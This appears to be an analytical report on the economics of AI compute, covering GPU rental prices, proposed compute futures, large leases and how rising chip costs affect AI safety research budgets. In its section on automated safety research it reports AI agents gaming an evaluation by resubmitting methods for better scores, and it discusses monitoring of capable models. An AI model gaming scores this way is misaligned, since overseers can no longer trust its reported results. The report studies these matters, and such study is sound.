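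Growth of 20% a year would be extraordinary for an economy but slow for compute. To grow 1.7 times a year, the same $100 of equipment would have to produce $70 of new equipment beyond replacement, and to match compute's recent threefold growth it would have to produce $200. The chip industry can grow faster than the economy by drawing in robots and money from elsewhere, but it still needs specialised machines such as ASML's. Robots also need chips, and Bara's estimate of the computing power a robot needs to handle objects corresponds to between one and a thousand H100s. A robot workforce could therefore worsen the shortage before helping to end it.

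AI systems that do research will also need results from the real world, however fast they think. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that can rely on reasoning or simulation, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. In chipmaking, researchers can use simulation to find a new manufacturing process, but engineers then have to run wafers through it to see how many chips work. Winning public approval also takes time, and better engineering cannot remove that delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

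### Whether demand or supply grows faster

The delays matter because prices can stay high for years after supply starts growing faster than demand. Suppose that each year AI research triples the number of chips buyers want at any given price, while supply grows 1.7 times. If the price elasticity of demand is one, the price rises by 3 ÷ 1.7, or about 76%, each year and reaches 5.5 times its starting level after three years. Then AI-run factories open, and supply begins to quadruple each year while demand still triples. The price now falls by a quarter each year, but takes about six years to return to its starting level.

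The price would rise less if buyers responded more strongly to it. At an elasticity of two, it would rise only 2.3-fold over the same three years. Starting to use AI in manufacturing earlier would limit the rise even more, since each year of delay in the first example multiplies the price by almost 1.8.

Demand for computing power is likely to grow before supply does. AI can easily test algorithms, which can then spread to every data centre at once, whereas factories need machines, materials, permits and time. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI will probably accelerate at narrow tasks with clear results, such as writing faster software, before it accelerates at messier work. Designing AI experiments is closer to those narrow tasks, while running a factory is closer to the messier work.

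They expect the economic loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips, to be slower than the research loop. They also point out that one growing company can buy more chips without much effect on prices. When all the leading companies do so at once, prices can rise substantially. If suppliers cannot make more chips, the extra revenue pushes up the price and makes chip owners richer without adding compute.

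Demand could also fade before the new factories open. If AI became much better at improving algorithms but not at work that customers pay for, AI companies would have no new revenue to spend on chips, and investors might stop funding the research. A large and lasting rise in the price of compute therefore requires AI to become more useful to customers while it is still little help in building chip factories.

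## How far computing power is a commodity

A buyer who will pay the market price for oil or wheat can nearly always get it, but a company that wants AI chips may find that nobody will rent to it at the daily quoted price. Forecasters still usually talk about the price of compute as if everyone paid the same one.

### How a GPU-hour compares with oil and electricity

Several exchanges wanted to open markets in compute derivatives in 2026, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, had to consider whether compute was suitable for them. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC asked whether compute can be stored, whether one producer's units can replace another's, how much of the supply the largest producers control, and whether there is a public record of sales. Its preliminary view was that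 compute may not yet be standardised, interchangeable or widely traded enough for such contracts.

Kelly Littlepage goes further in Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute*, saying that compute fails every test of a commodity because it isn't interchangeable and can't be stored or transported. He runs OneChronos, which is building a market for goods that are hard to trade, so he has reason to stress the difficulty.

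| Test | Oil | Electricity | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform quality | Standard grades | Uniform within a grid | Same chip, but different networking, security and reliability |
| Interchangeable suppliers | Yes, within a grade | Yes, within a grid | Mostly for small jobs |
| Storage | Tanks | Limited and expensive | None |
| Transport | Ships and pipelines | Power lines with limited capacity | Results travel easily, but chips that work together must be close |
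| Trusted price | Long-established benchmarks | Public auctions in many regions | Rival indexes, with most spending in private deals |

Storage keeps today's price of oil close to next year's. If oil costs $60 a barrel now and buyers will pay $80 for delivery in a year, a trader can buy a barrel, spend $5 on storage and interest, and make $15. Traders who do this push up today's price and push down next year's until the profit disappears. They can't do the same with GPU-hours, because GPU-hours can't be stored. A cloud company with 10,000 chips that rents out 80% of them loses 48,000 GPU-hours a day that it can't sell later in a shortage. Prices can therefore swing more sharply than they would if GPU-hours could be stored.

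Unused computing capacity can't be saved for later, and neither can a power plant's, yet exchanges run large markets in electricity futures. The CFTC cites electricity as a precedent. Compute therefore doesn't need to be storable to trade like a commodity, but its units do need to be interchangeable, and they are less so than units of electricity.

### Why identical chips can be different products

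Two H100s do the same calculations, but a customer also rents the network that connects them and the building they stand in. Someone running a small model on a single chip can use almost any provider. A company training a model on 1,024 chips needs them in one place with fast connections, because the chips constantly exchange data. It can't use the same number of chips scattered among 50 providers instead. The company may also refuse to put a valuable model in a data centre with weak security.

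Littlepage's point about transport is therefore only partly right. A researcher in London can use a chip in Texas, since data and results travel over the internet. But a customer who has to keep medical records in one country can't process them on cheap chips in another, and a cloud company can't combine spare chips in ten cities into one good training cluster.

These divisions can leave large price gaps. In November 2026, SpaceX was asking $10 to $12 an hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips, while the B300's price on one index was $7.19. Asking prices are usually higher than what customers pay, which may explain part of the gap. If computing power traded like oil, traders would have bought from the cheaper seller and resold to the other's customers.

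OneChronos hopes to deal with this through combinatorial auctions, in which customers bid for a whole package of chips. It is working with Paul Milgrom, an economist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on auctions and developed a similar system for selling wireless spectrum. Suppose a provider has 64 connected chips. One company needs all of them and offers $4 an hour for each, while smaller customers offer $5 each for 24 chips and $2 each for the other 40. If the provider auctions the chips one at a time, the company wins only 40 and pays for a cluster too small to use. In a combinatorial auction, it can bid $256 an hour for all 64 or nothing. The smaller bids add up to only $200, so the company wins the whole cluster.

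Auctions don't solve the problem of chips becoming outdated. As Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* points out, each new generation of Nvidia chips changes the value of the older ones, whereas a barrel of oil is as useful as it was ten years ago. An exchange would need new contracts every few years, and trading would be split between old and new chips. The CFTC mentions contracts for a volume of tokens as an alternative. These wouldn't tie the price to one chip, but tokens from a leading model and a small one differ far more than two H100s do.

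### The futures that missed their opening date

A futures contract fixes a price now for something the buyer will need later. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) planned to open two such contracts on 5 October 2026, one for the H100 chip and one for the B200. Each would represent a month's rent for one chip and follow an index of hourly rents from Silicon Data. The contracts would settle in cash, so a buyer would receive money if rents rose but would not get the use of any chips.

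CME's GPU futures did not open on time. Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October. On 23 October, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later", Basar (2026) reported in *CME on Track for Record Year*. On 29 October, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions and that exchanges were still preparing to launch. CME's contracts therefore had no trading volume by the end of October.

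Some smaller markets were already open. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that Duffy complained about the long review because Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, already offered a similar product. The start-up Ornn also runs a market for trading compute under an exemption for small operations.

The CFTC had good reason for caution, because a cloud company may be able to influence the index it bets on. Some indexes use prices that providers post themselves. Suppose a provider holds 10,000 contracts that gain value when the H100 index rises, each covering the 730 hours in an average month. If it can push the final index up by ten cents, it makes $730,000. Raising its posted price may cost it little, since most of its customers pay privately agreed rates.

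An index of completed rentals is harder to manipulate, but a provider could still arrange or delay deals around the day of settlement. Even limits on how many contracts one trader may hold are difficult to set, according to *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis of the CFTC's questions. Regulators usually base these limits on how much of the commodity sellers could deliver, and there is no settled way to measure that for compute.

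Public data on the size of the whole market is also lacking. Federico Bandi, in a paper cited by the CFTC, estimates that the chips installed at the end of 2025 provided between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion of compute a year.

### A hedge worked in numbers

Suppose a company will need 100 H100s for one month next spring, and futures for that month trade at $3 an hour. It buys 100 contracts, which cover 73,000 GPU-hours, so it expects to pay $219,000. If the index and the company's own rent both rise to $4, it pays $292,000 in rent but gains $73,000 on the futures, so the net cost is still $219,000. If both fall to $2, it pays $146,000 in rent and loses $73,000 on the futures, so the net cost is again $219,000 and the company doesn't benefit from the lower price.

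This works only if the company's rent moves with the index:

net cost per hour = rent paid − (final index − futures price)

| What happens | Final index | Company's rent | Net cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise equally | $4 | $4 | $3 |
| Both fall equally | $2 | $2 | $3 |
| The company's rent rises more | $4 | $5 | $4 |
| Only the company's rent rises | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| Only the index falls | $2 | $3 | $4 |

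In the last case the hedge makes the company worse off, because its rent would have been $3 without the contracts. The gap between an index and what a particular customer pays, which traders call the basis, could be large for compute. Silicon Data's chief executive says in an earlier CME Group announcement that prices can vary dramatically by provider, region and type of contract. Silicon Data's indexes follow on-demand rents, so they may also be a poor match for what a company pays on a three-year lease.

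A hedge can also fail in a shortage. An index based on posted prices might barely move when providers sell out, and futures tied to it would then pay almost nothing to a customer who has to rent elsewhere at a much higher price.

Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced a rival product with Ornn in May. ICE plans to use Ornn's index, which counts only completed spot rentals, and may offer contracts for the H100, H200, B200 and RTX 5090. These would also settle in cash and need regulatory approval. An index of completed deals should follow actual rents more closely, although it leaves out customers who couldn't find chips to rent.

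A futures contract on H200 rents would have been useful in 2026, because nobody could have known in January how many H100 contracts would offset a rise in the H200's rent. Suppose a company paid $2.50 an hour for an H200 that month and bought H100 futures at $2 as protection. If the H200's rent then rose by 160% and the H100's by 35%, as one report on that year's prices found, the company would have paid $4 more an hour for each H200 and recovered only 70 cents from each H100 contract. It would have needed almost six H100 contracts for each H200. Another report on the same data put the increases at 143% and 54%, which would make the right number just over three.

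ICE also plans futures on an index from NATIVX that adjusts for regional differences in power costs, which ICE says makes compute prices easier to compare. The adjustment probably removes only a small part of the variation, since Dylan Patel estimates that doubling the price of electricity adds about ten cents to the hourly cost of an H100. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that a third company, Architect, is developing its own contracts. If the three divide the trade, each market will have fewer buyers and sellers, and its prices will be easier to move.

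Futures might help customers most by making it easier to finance new chips. A neocloud could sell futures to fix part of its income in advance, so its lenders would worry less about a fall in rents. But loans for chips run for several years, so the neocloud would need someone willing to buy futures that far ahead.

### How sellers choose their customers

When chips run short, sellers often keep the posted price the same and choose which customers to serve, rather than raising the price until demand falls to match supply.

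Long commitments appeal to sellers because they make borrowing cheaper. In the earlier cost illustration, a contract that lowers a neocloud's cost of capital from 18% to 10% saves it 34 cents an hour. A customer who wants a chip for a month would have to pay at least that much more to be equally attractive, and the neocloud would still have to find a new customer afterwards. Sellers also like large customers because one contract for 10,000 chips is easier to sell and manage than 1,000 contracts for ten.

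A minimum order can greatly raise the price a small customer pays for the computing it needs, even if the hourly rate doesn't rise. A research group that needs one H100 for a week would pay about $590 at $3.53 an hour, the median advertised price in mid-October. If the only provider with chips requires customers to rent a server of eight for a month, the group has to rent 5,840 GPU-hours. Even at the lower rate of $2.74, that costs about $16,000, or $95 for each hour the group needed.

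Long leases have a similar effect. A start-up that needs eight chips for three months would pay about $61,000 at $3.50 per chip per hour. A one-year contract at the lower rate of $2.60 would cost about $182,000. The start-up could recover some of that by renting the chips to someone else for the other nine months, if its contract allows it and rental prices have not fallen by then.

Cloud companies can also ration chips through quotas, which limit how many a customer's account may run at once. A provider that lowers a customer's quota from 64 chips to eight removes most of that customer's access without changing the published price. Under interruptible rental, the provider can also take a chip back while the customer is using it. A customer who saves progress every hour then loses about half an hour of work on average, plus the time it takes to find another chip.

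### The SpaceX leases

Google's reported lease from SpaceX shows how much a very large customer will pay for chips it can get at once. Google reportedly pays $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $8,180 per chip per month. Over a 730-hour month, that is $11.20 per chip per hour, roughly twice the spot price. The same GPU-hours would cost about $450 million a month less at the spot price.

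Google probably could not have rented 110,000 chips at the spot price. Spot prices describe deals for a few chips or a few hundred, and a customer trying to rent 110,000 would use up the cheap offers and drive up the price. The lease may also cover services that a spot rental leaves out. Even so, Google, which designs its own chips and runs one of the largest cloud businesses, had to rent from a competitor at double the spot price.

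An AI company can afford to pay more for compute if its models earn enough. If compute had cost Anthropic twice as much in the first half of 2026, the company would still have brought in $3.42 for every dollar it spent on compute for customers. A research group that sells nothing has no such income to cover a higher rent.

However, the largest customers do not always pay more. SpaceX offered new customers the roughly 50,000 H200s that Anthropic was renting, at about $5 an hour per chip, when the market rate was $6.53. At that price the chips would bring in about $180 million a month, some $56 million less than at the market rate. A customer able to take all 50,000 was in a strong position to bargain, because it would spare SpaceX the risk of leaving many of them idle. SpaceX's small customers had been paying $15 or more an hour for its Blackwell chips, about a third more than Google was paying.

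Very large customers thus paid a premium when they urgently needed a huge cluster, and could expect a discount when the seller urgently needed a customer. Smaller customers have less influence in either situation, but they benefit when a seller has to rent out chips that nobody else took.

### Who controls the compute

A few companies already control much of the supply. If OpenAI and Anthropic take a third of the 30 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2026, 20 gigawatts are left for everyone else. In his scenario for 2028, which he considers very aggressive, the two companies take 70% to 80% of 70 gigawatts, leaving 14 to 21 gigawatts. The total would more than double, but the amount left for other customers would stay about the same or shrink.

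These are estimates from one research firm. Some of the remaining capacity would go to companies such as Google and Meta for their own use. But when the leading companies move to newer chips, the older ones remain available for small customers to rent.

Little of the new capacity reaches the open market. Belt and Thomas report that customers reserve 92% of the capacity of new data centres before construction. If that share applies to the 30 gigawatts, only 2.4 gigawatts remain, about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic take. Some of the early customers are probably cloud companies that rent the chips out again, so small customers can rent more than this, but only on those companies' terms. The CFTC warned that dominant companies may be able to influence prices and give favoured customers better terms. It did not estimate how likely this is, and asked the industry for figures on how much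 the largest suppliers control.

This concentration matters less to customers who need one chip, because their work can run almost anywhere and online marketplaces bring together many small sellers. A university or start-up that needs 64 or 512 connected chips for a few weeks has more difficulty. Marketplaces that rent out single chips can't fill an order that large, and a provider that can sign a three-year lease with someone else has little interest in such a small or short one.

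To plan, such a customer needs both a price index and an offer that states the number of connected chips, the start date, the shortest lease and whether the provider may take the chips back. It may also need to budget for delays. If a team of five costs $60,000 a month and waits two months for a cluster, the delay costs $120,000. Renting 64 chips for 24 days at $3 per chip per hour would cost less, roughly $111,000.

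The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get access to large amounts of it. The CFTC cited this goal when it took up compute futures. CME's contracts would be small enough for these customers, since a month of one H100 at $3 an hour comes to about $2,190. The contracts could protect a customer's budget against rising rental prices, but a customer who couldn't find a provider would receive cash and still have no chips. A contract that delivered the chips would help more, but the CFTC expects most compute derivatives to settle in cash at first because delivering compute is difficult.

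## Whether safety researchers can still afford compute

Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some need no AI chips, while others need more than most research grants could pay for. A rise in chip rents from $2 to $20 an hour would therefore hardly affect some projects and end others.

### How much compute safety work needs

Theoretical safety research is the cheapest kind, because much of it takes little more than a laptop. The Alignment Project, a British fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, supports such work in game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

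Experiments on small models cost little more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that correct ten common faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each method had about 30 minutes on one H200 to train a model with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At $3 an hour, the chip costs $1.50 per attempt, and at $20 an hour, it costs $10.

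Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, is expensive when the model is large. Each parameter usually takes two bytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, or at least two H100s. Renting two for a week costs about $1,000 at $3 per chip per hour. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 25 chips, which in practice means four servers with eight chips each. Renting those servers for a month costs about $70,000 at $3 per chip per hour and $467,000 at $20.

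Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, get more expensive as models take on longer tasks. Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 200 tasks, lets it try each one five times, and pays $5 per million tokens. If each attempt uses two million tokens, the evaluation costs $10,000. If the tasks become ten times as long, it costs $100,000, and the evaluator has to pay again for the next model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that tests of models' hacking skills are becoming prohibitively expensive because they use so much compute.

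Such tests have other expenses besides compute. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so information about 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model took the test.

Training a model from scratch uses far more compute than adjusting a finished one. A researcher might do it to test whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token of data. A model with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens would need about 33,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. At $3 an hour, that costs about $100,000, and the researcher also needs to train a second model on the unfiltered data for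 comparison.

### What a fixed grant buys

A grant of $1 million, spent entirely on compute, buys 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, 333,000 at $3 and 50,000 at $20. The table shows how many times the grant would pay for each kind of work, assuming every chip rents at the same rate.

| Work | GPU-hours each time | At $2 | At $3 | At $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model for half an hour | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 667,000 | 100,000 |
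| Running five chips for 48 hours | 240 | 2,083 | 1,389 | 208 |
| Studying a trillion-parameter model for a month | 23,360 | 21 | 14 | 2 |
| Training an eight-billion-parameter model from scratch | 33,000 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |

At $20, a group can still afford as many small experiments as it could use, but it can't afford to train even two 8-billion-parameter models to compare.

Most grants also have to pay staff. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or about $300,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. That would rent 11 chips day and night for a year at $3 per GPU-hour, but fewer than two at $20. At the higher price, a group that uses one chip per researcher would still spend more on people than on compute, while a group that uses ten would spend most of its money on chips. Universities often pay much less than $150 an hour, which makes compute a larger share of their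 costs.

Better software will make this year's experiments cheaper to repeat, but it doesn't help researchers who need to study the newest models, because those models keep getting larger and taking on longer tasks.

Small groups may also have to rent chips for longer than they need. Tunguz (2026) reports that CoreWeave extended its minimum contract from one year to three in the spring, when Blackwell chips each rented for $4.08 an hour. At that rate, an eight-chip server would cost about $860,000 over three years, most of a $1 million grant.

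### When AI systems do the safety research

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows how cheap some safety research could become. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results. A separate program then scored the trained models on test questions the agents had not seen.

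The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a further test the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

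An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Renting an H200 chip for each agent for the full 48 hours, at the November 2026 market rate of $6.53 an hour, would add about $1,570, bringing the total to roughly $2,530. People working the same combined 240 hours with the same chips would cost about $37,600.

Almost all of the agents' cost is compute, since they run on chips too. If the price of compute rose tenfold and the price of running the agents rose with it, the automated project would cost ten times as much, about $25,300. The cost of the project with human researchers would rise by only 38%, to about $51,700. Automation therefore makes safety research cheaper at these prices, but makes its cost depend almost entirely on the price of compute.

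More agents also need more chips for experiments, as in other AI research, and harder problems would use much more compute for each attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. Suppose testing one method took 64 chips for three days instead of one chip for 30 minutes. Each test would use about 4,600 GPU-hours and cost roughly $14,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. At $20 per GPU-hour, it would cost $92,000, and a $1 million grant would pay for only ten tests, far too few for the trial and error that worked in the experiment.

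Agents can also produce work faster than people can check it. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods across all their runs, and their automated monitor found cheating in 39. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Having a person spend an hour checking each method would cost $240,000, about 100 times the cost of renting the chips that trained the models, at $3 an hour.

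Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research is most dangerous where nobody has a reliable test of success, because it could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults that existing tests can measure. Their results are good evidence that compute can replace people on well-defined safety problems, but provide little evidence about less well-defined ones.

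### Who supplies compute now

Some governments give researchers time on public machines. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and offers time on government supercomputers and on machines that companies contribute. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, enough for about 48 million GPU-hours a year running nonstop. California's CalCompute is still a plan, and the 2025 law behind it gives a state consortium until 1 January 2027 to report on how to build it. None of the three is reserved for safety research, so safety researchers have to compete for time with researchers in many other fields.

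The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is aimed at safety researchers. About £27 million is available for some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is at most £450,000 per project on average, and grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. A £50,000 grant is worth about $67,000, which would buy 22,000 GPU-hours at $3 an hour or 3,350 at $20 an hour. Grant holders may also get access to compute, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Amazon's cloud business among the backers.

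The largest recent donation came from Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised British researchers $50 million of compute a year for five years, through cloud companies in the UK. It is for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Because the pledge is in dollars, the amount of compute researchers get depends on the hourly price at which the cloud companies count it. At $3 an hour, $50 million would pay for 16.7 million GPU-hours a year, or about 1,900 chips running constantly. At $20 an hour, it would pay for about 285 chips.

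American researchers have had a similar offer, though for science in general. A new company called National Compute plans to give $100 million in compute credits to the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery, according to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3 in *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*.

AI companies also support outside researchers directly. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship offers a monthly stipend, compute support and credits for OpenAI's models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Fellows don't get access to the company's internal systems. Applications closed on 3 May, applicants were to hear by 25 July, and work was to start on 14 September, 19 weeks after the deadline. The Alignment Project took even longer, launching in the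 summer of 2025 and making its first awards in February 2026. Both schedules are too slow for researchers who need compute for a model that comes out next month.

Philanthropic funding is growing, but much of it is meant for causes other than safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $1 billion in grants over a year, part of a $25 billion commitment. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) lists life science, health and AI's effects on jobs and mental health among the causes the foundation will support. It is unclear how much of the money will reach technical safety research.

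### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI made the largest promise of compute for safety. It set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Kahn (2024) interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all of them said the team never received anything close to that.

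OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though the team was using far less than a fifth of the company's compute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been struggling for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

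A later New Yorker investigation, reported by Tech Brew, found that the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. The team worked inside one of the richest AI companies, but it already faced the kind of shortage that a tenfold rise in chip rents might cause for a group on a fixed grant, because managers gave the chips to other work.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would also have become a smaller share of the company's total. The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a leading company's compute triples each year, that amount falls to 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

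Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the commitment in an August 2024 post quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024). He promised at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". This version doesn't fix the amount at the level of July 2023, but it is easier to meet, because "safety efforts" could include routine filtering of harmful requests in ChatGPT as well as research.

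In August 2026, OpenAI introduced closer monitoring of its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. If it covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would need extra chips equal to 5% of the total. Those chips would be used to run the models safely and wouldn't be available to researchers for experiments.

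Anthropic has published an estimate that its safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development done by AI systems used about 12%. The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety.

Six per cent of Anthropic's research compute is still a great deal. According to its accounts, the company spent about $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, it came to roughly $350 million, or $59 million a month. Anthropic would then be using more compute for safety each month than Nvidia is giving British researchers in a year.

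### Ways to protect a research budget

Suppose a group will need 100,000 GPU-hours next year, and renting a GPU now costs $3 an hour. The table compares what the group would pay if the price rose to $20 or fell to $1.

| Remedy | Cost at $20 | Cost at $1 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting as needed | $2 million | $100,000 | High prices, or no chips to rent |
| Reserving a year ahead at $3 | $300,000 | $300,000 | The group needs different chips, or the provider fails |
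| Owning 16 chips | About $240,000 plus electricity | About $240,000 plus electricity | Idle or outdated chips |
| Buying futures at $3 | About $300,000 | About $300,000 | The group's rent doesn't follow the index |
| Investing in AI shares | $2 million less gains | $100,000 plus losses | Shares rise less than rents |
| Receiving a grant in GPU-hours | Funder pays $2 million | Funder pays $100,000 | The funder runs out of money |
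| Using a reserved share of a cluster | Host gives up $2 million | Host gives up $100,000 | The host takes the chips back |

**Buying ahead** is the simplest protection. But if rents fall to $1, the group will have overpaid by $200,000, although it may be able to sublet hours it doesn't need. This risk grows with the length of the contract. A group that signed for three years in October 2026 might have regretted it within weeks, when some multi-year rents reportedly dropped by 30% to 40%.

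**Owning chips** suits groups that run small models all the time. Sixteen chips in use 70% of the time provide about 98,000 chip-hours a year, and the cost in the table is based on Feng and Stiller's estimate of $2.40 an hour. But the group needs about $670,000 upfront for the servers, networking and storage, and someone to maintain them. If prices fall, it can at least keep using the chips for little more than the cost of power and repairs.

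Futures protect the budget but don't supply any chips. Protecting 100,000 hours would take about 137 of CME's planned contracts. If the rent then fell to $1 an hour, the group would owe about $200,000 on them. It would save the same amount on rent over the year, but it might have to pay before it had saved the money, which could be difficult for a small charity.

**Mission hedging** means investing in assets that gain value when the problem a funder cares about gets worse. A funder worried about AI might buy shares in chip makers, so that it has more to give if AI grows quickly and compute becomes expensive. Suppose it puts $300,000 into such shares. If rents rise to $20 per GPU-hour and the shares triple, it has $900,000, enough for 45,000 GPU-hours rather than the 15,000 it could have afforded without the investment. If rents fall to $1 and the shares halve, its $150,000 still buys 150,000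 hours.

The hedge works only if the funder picks companies that profit from the shortage. In 2026 SK Hynix's operating profit rose more than sevenfold in a year, while the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose to about 18% even though GPU rents had risen. The OpenAI Foundation already has a very large hedge, a stake in OpenAI that the company valued at $130 billion in 2025. It will have more to give if OpenAI thrives, but not if a competitor does. A funder with such a stake may also hesitate to support research that could slow down the companies it has invested in.

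Grants in GPU-hours move the price risk from researchers to funders, who can usually bear it more easily. A funder with 60 projects that each need 100,000 hours could rent about 700 chips for a year and divide the time between them. It could also negotiate for large connected clusters that none of the projects could rent alone. The grants would have to let researchers exchange hours on one generation of chips for hours on another, since a researcher promised H100 hours in 2026 may need something newer by 2028. If prices fall, the funder can use the savings to support more projects.

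A reserved share of a computing cluster gives researchers chips directly, so they don't need a larger budget when prices rise. Five per cent of Isambard-AI would be 272 chips, or about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year. Those hours would be worth about $7 million at $3 an hour and about $48 million at $20. The host therefore has the most reason to take the chips back when prices are high, which is also when researchers most need them, as OpenAI's Superalignment team discovered.

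In one of several proposals for stronger commitments from AI companies, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) suggests that companies promise a quarter of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scores 169. The 25% figure is based on the share of a nuclear plant's construction cost that often goes to safety, which is a loose comparison. The trigger is a better idea, since anyone can check whether a model has reached the score.

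In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer that governments prepare incentives for companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. The incentives would apply only if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Either plan would need a rule for what counts as safety work and a published figure for the compute that work receives each quarter, both of which OpenAI's promise lacked.

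Grants in GPU-hours are probably the best protection against rising prices for most outside researchers. The funder would buy part of the compute in advance and rent the rest as needed. Owning a few chips makes sense for a group that always has work for them. Futures and AI shares are better suited to large funders, who can wait out a loss.

### Whether money is the main limit

Many safety researchers would gain little from cheaper chips, because they lack access to the models they want to study. Evaluators told Axios that AI companies sometimes give them days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Evaluators often have to share one connection, and the company limits how much each connection can be used.

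Suppose the connection handles a million tokens a minute and five evaluators share it equally. The two-billion-token evaluation in the earlier example would take one of them almost seven days. If the company releases the model after three days, the evaluator can't finish in time, however large its budget.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give evaluators access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He sees the short testing periods, restricted access and expensive tests as consequences of this.

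In November 2026, OpenAI signed a different kind of agreement with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Outsiders could not do this however much compute they rented. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI will supply unreleased models, training data and the compute for independent tests.

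Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators get the compute they need, but they depend on the company they are evaluating to provide it.

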